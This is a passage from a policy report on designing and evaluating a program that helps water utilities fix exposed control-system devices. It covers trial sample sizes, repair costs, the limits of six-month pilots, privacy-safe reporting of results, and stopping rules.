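Here p is the share of waiting utilities that fix the weakness, and q is the share of visited utilities that do. The 7.85 reflects the usual standard of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of finding one when none exists.

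A reasonable guess for p is 40 percent, because every utility has already had a warning. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), about 40 percent of website owners who were warned by email fixed the problem, compared with 4.3 percent of those who got no warning.

| Share fixed with a visit | Utilities needed in total | If one contractor's customers tend to act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 1,540 |
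| 60% | 190 | 380 |
| 70% | 80 | 160 |

The last column doubles the total, which is about right if each contractor serves six utilities in the test and those utilities' results are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.2).

Cost can help determine which difference is worth detecting. Suppose visits cost an average of $2,000 per utility. If they lead 20 more in every 100 utilities to make the repair, each extra repair costs $10,000. If they lead only 10 more to do so, each costs $20,000. At the lower estimate of the attack risk, 0.2 percent a year, closing the modem at the 2,500-person system in the earlier example prevents about $2,400 of loss a year. An extra repair there would recover its cost in about four years at $10,000, but would take more than eight at $20,000. A difference of 20 percentage points is therefore a sensible target, and detecting it requires about 380 utilities.

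All 380 utilities must have an exposed device, and one state may not have that many. Censys found only about 400 exposed control screens at water facilities nationwide, though bare controllers would add to that number. A test in a state with 80 exposed utilities could detect only a very large gain, from 40 to 80 percent, so several states would have to run the test together. A test with 380 utilities is manageable, since Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues ran a cybersecurity experiment with 670 small and medium-sized companies (*Falling and failing (to learn)*, 2025).

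With six groups of 65 utilities, the program could scan for two months and then start a new group every two months, from month 3 to month 13. In month 10, the first three groups (195 utilities) would have had at least three months to finish repairs, while the last two (130) would still be waiting. The program would compare these two sets and combine the result with comparisons from other months. The trial would end in month 18, and the program would scan again a year after the last group started. A statistician should redo these numbers for the actual schedule.

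A one-year test is impractical for measuring a drop in attacks. If attacks hit 0.2 percent of utilities a year and the program halved that rate, the test would need about 47,000 utilities, nearly every community water system in the country.

### What six months can show

OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC lasts six months, as does Project Watershed 250, by one account. Texas Cyber Command's announcement of Project Watershed 250 lists no outcome measures or comparison group.

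Six months is long enough to learn how many operators respond, how many hours the work takes them, where they drop out and whether analysts can keep up. It can also be long enough to detect a large difference in quick repairs, such as unplugging a cable. Repairs that have to wait for a contractor will often be unfinished by then. Early groups of English councils had made mixed progress a year after they got their money.

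A short pilot can't show whether repairs last. OECD OPSI's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs* describes a large Dutch experiment in which a fake phishing message made employees more careful in the short term but not in the medium or long term. Closing off an exposed modem should have a longer-lasting effect than changing employees' habits, but only later scans can confirm that.

Rare accidents are also easy to miss. If technicians make 100 changes without disrupting a plant, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, making one change at each of 45,000 utilities would cause 1,350 disruptions.

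### What to publish

The program should publish its measures and its comparison before it starts, so nobody can pick the most flattering ones afterwards. At the end, it should publish the count at every stage, the results for each size of utility, the disruptions and the hours. Someone who doesn't sell the service should do the counting.

NRECA (2025) shares participation figures only in aggregate and anonymously, and each cooperative decides whether to announce its own participation. That is a good starting rule, but even a total can reveal too much. In a small state, reporting "one exposed system serving under 500 people" nearly identifies the utility. The program can merge any group of fewer than ten utilities into a larger one and withhold the number of open weaknesses until operators have had time to fix them. It should never publish names, network addresses, or a device model together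 with a county. Maass and colleagues encourage researchers to release carefully cleaned data and the code behind their results, but here the code and the totals would be enough.

### When to change or stop

The program should also set its stopping rules in advance. If a change cuts off a town's water or leaves a pump running the wrong control program, technicians should stop making that kind of change everywhere until they know the cause.

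Other problems call for a different method. If fewer than 30 percent of utilities answer within three months, someone the utilities already know should make the calls. If fewer than half of confirmed weaknesses are fixed after 90 days, the program should move money from finding weaknesses to repairing them, and it can stop scanning new utilities until it catches up. These thresholds are judgments, and a program might reasonably choose others.

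The program should wait for the planned comparison before deciding about visits. Checking every month and stopping at the first good result would make it more likely to mistake chance for a real gain. With 390 utilities, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points. If the visited groups are less than 6 points ahead at the end, a true gain of 20 points is unlikely, and the program should drop the visits and keep the cheap warnings. If the lead is between 6 and 20 points, it could keep visiting utilities that supply a hospital while it collects more data.

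Before it closes, a program should finish the repairs it has started and give each operator the name of someone to call. If a utility's modem has been unplugged but no gateway installed, its contractor still needs a way to log in and, without help, may plug the modem back in.
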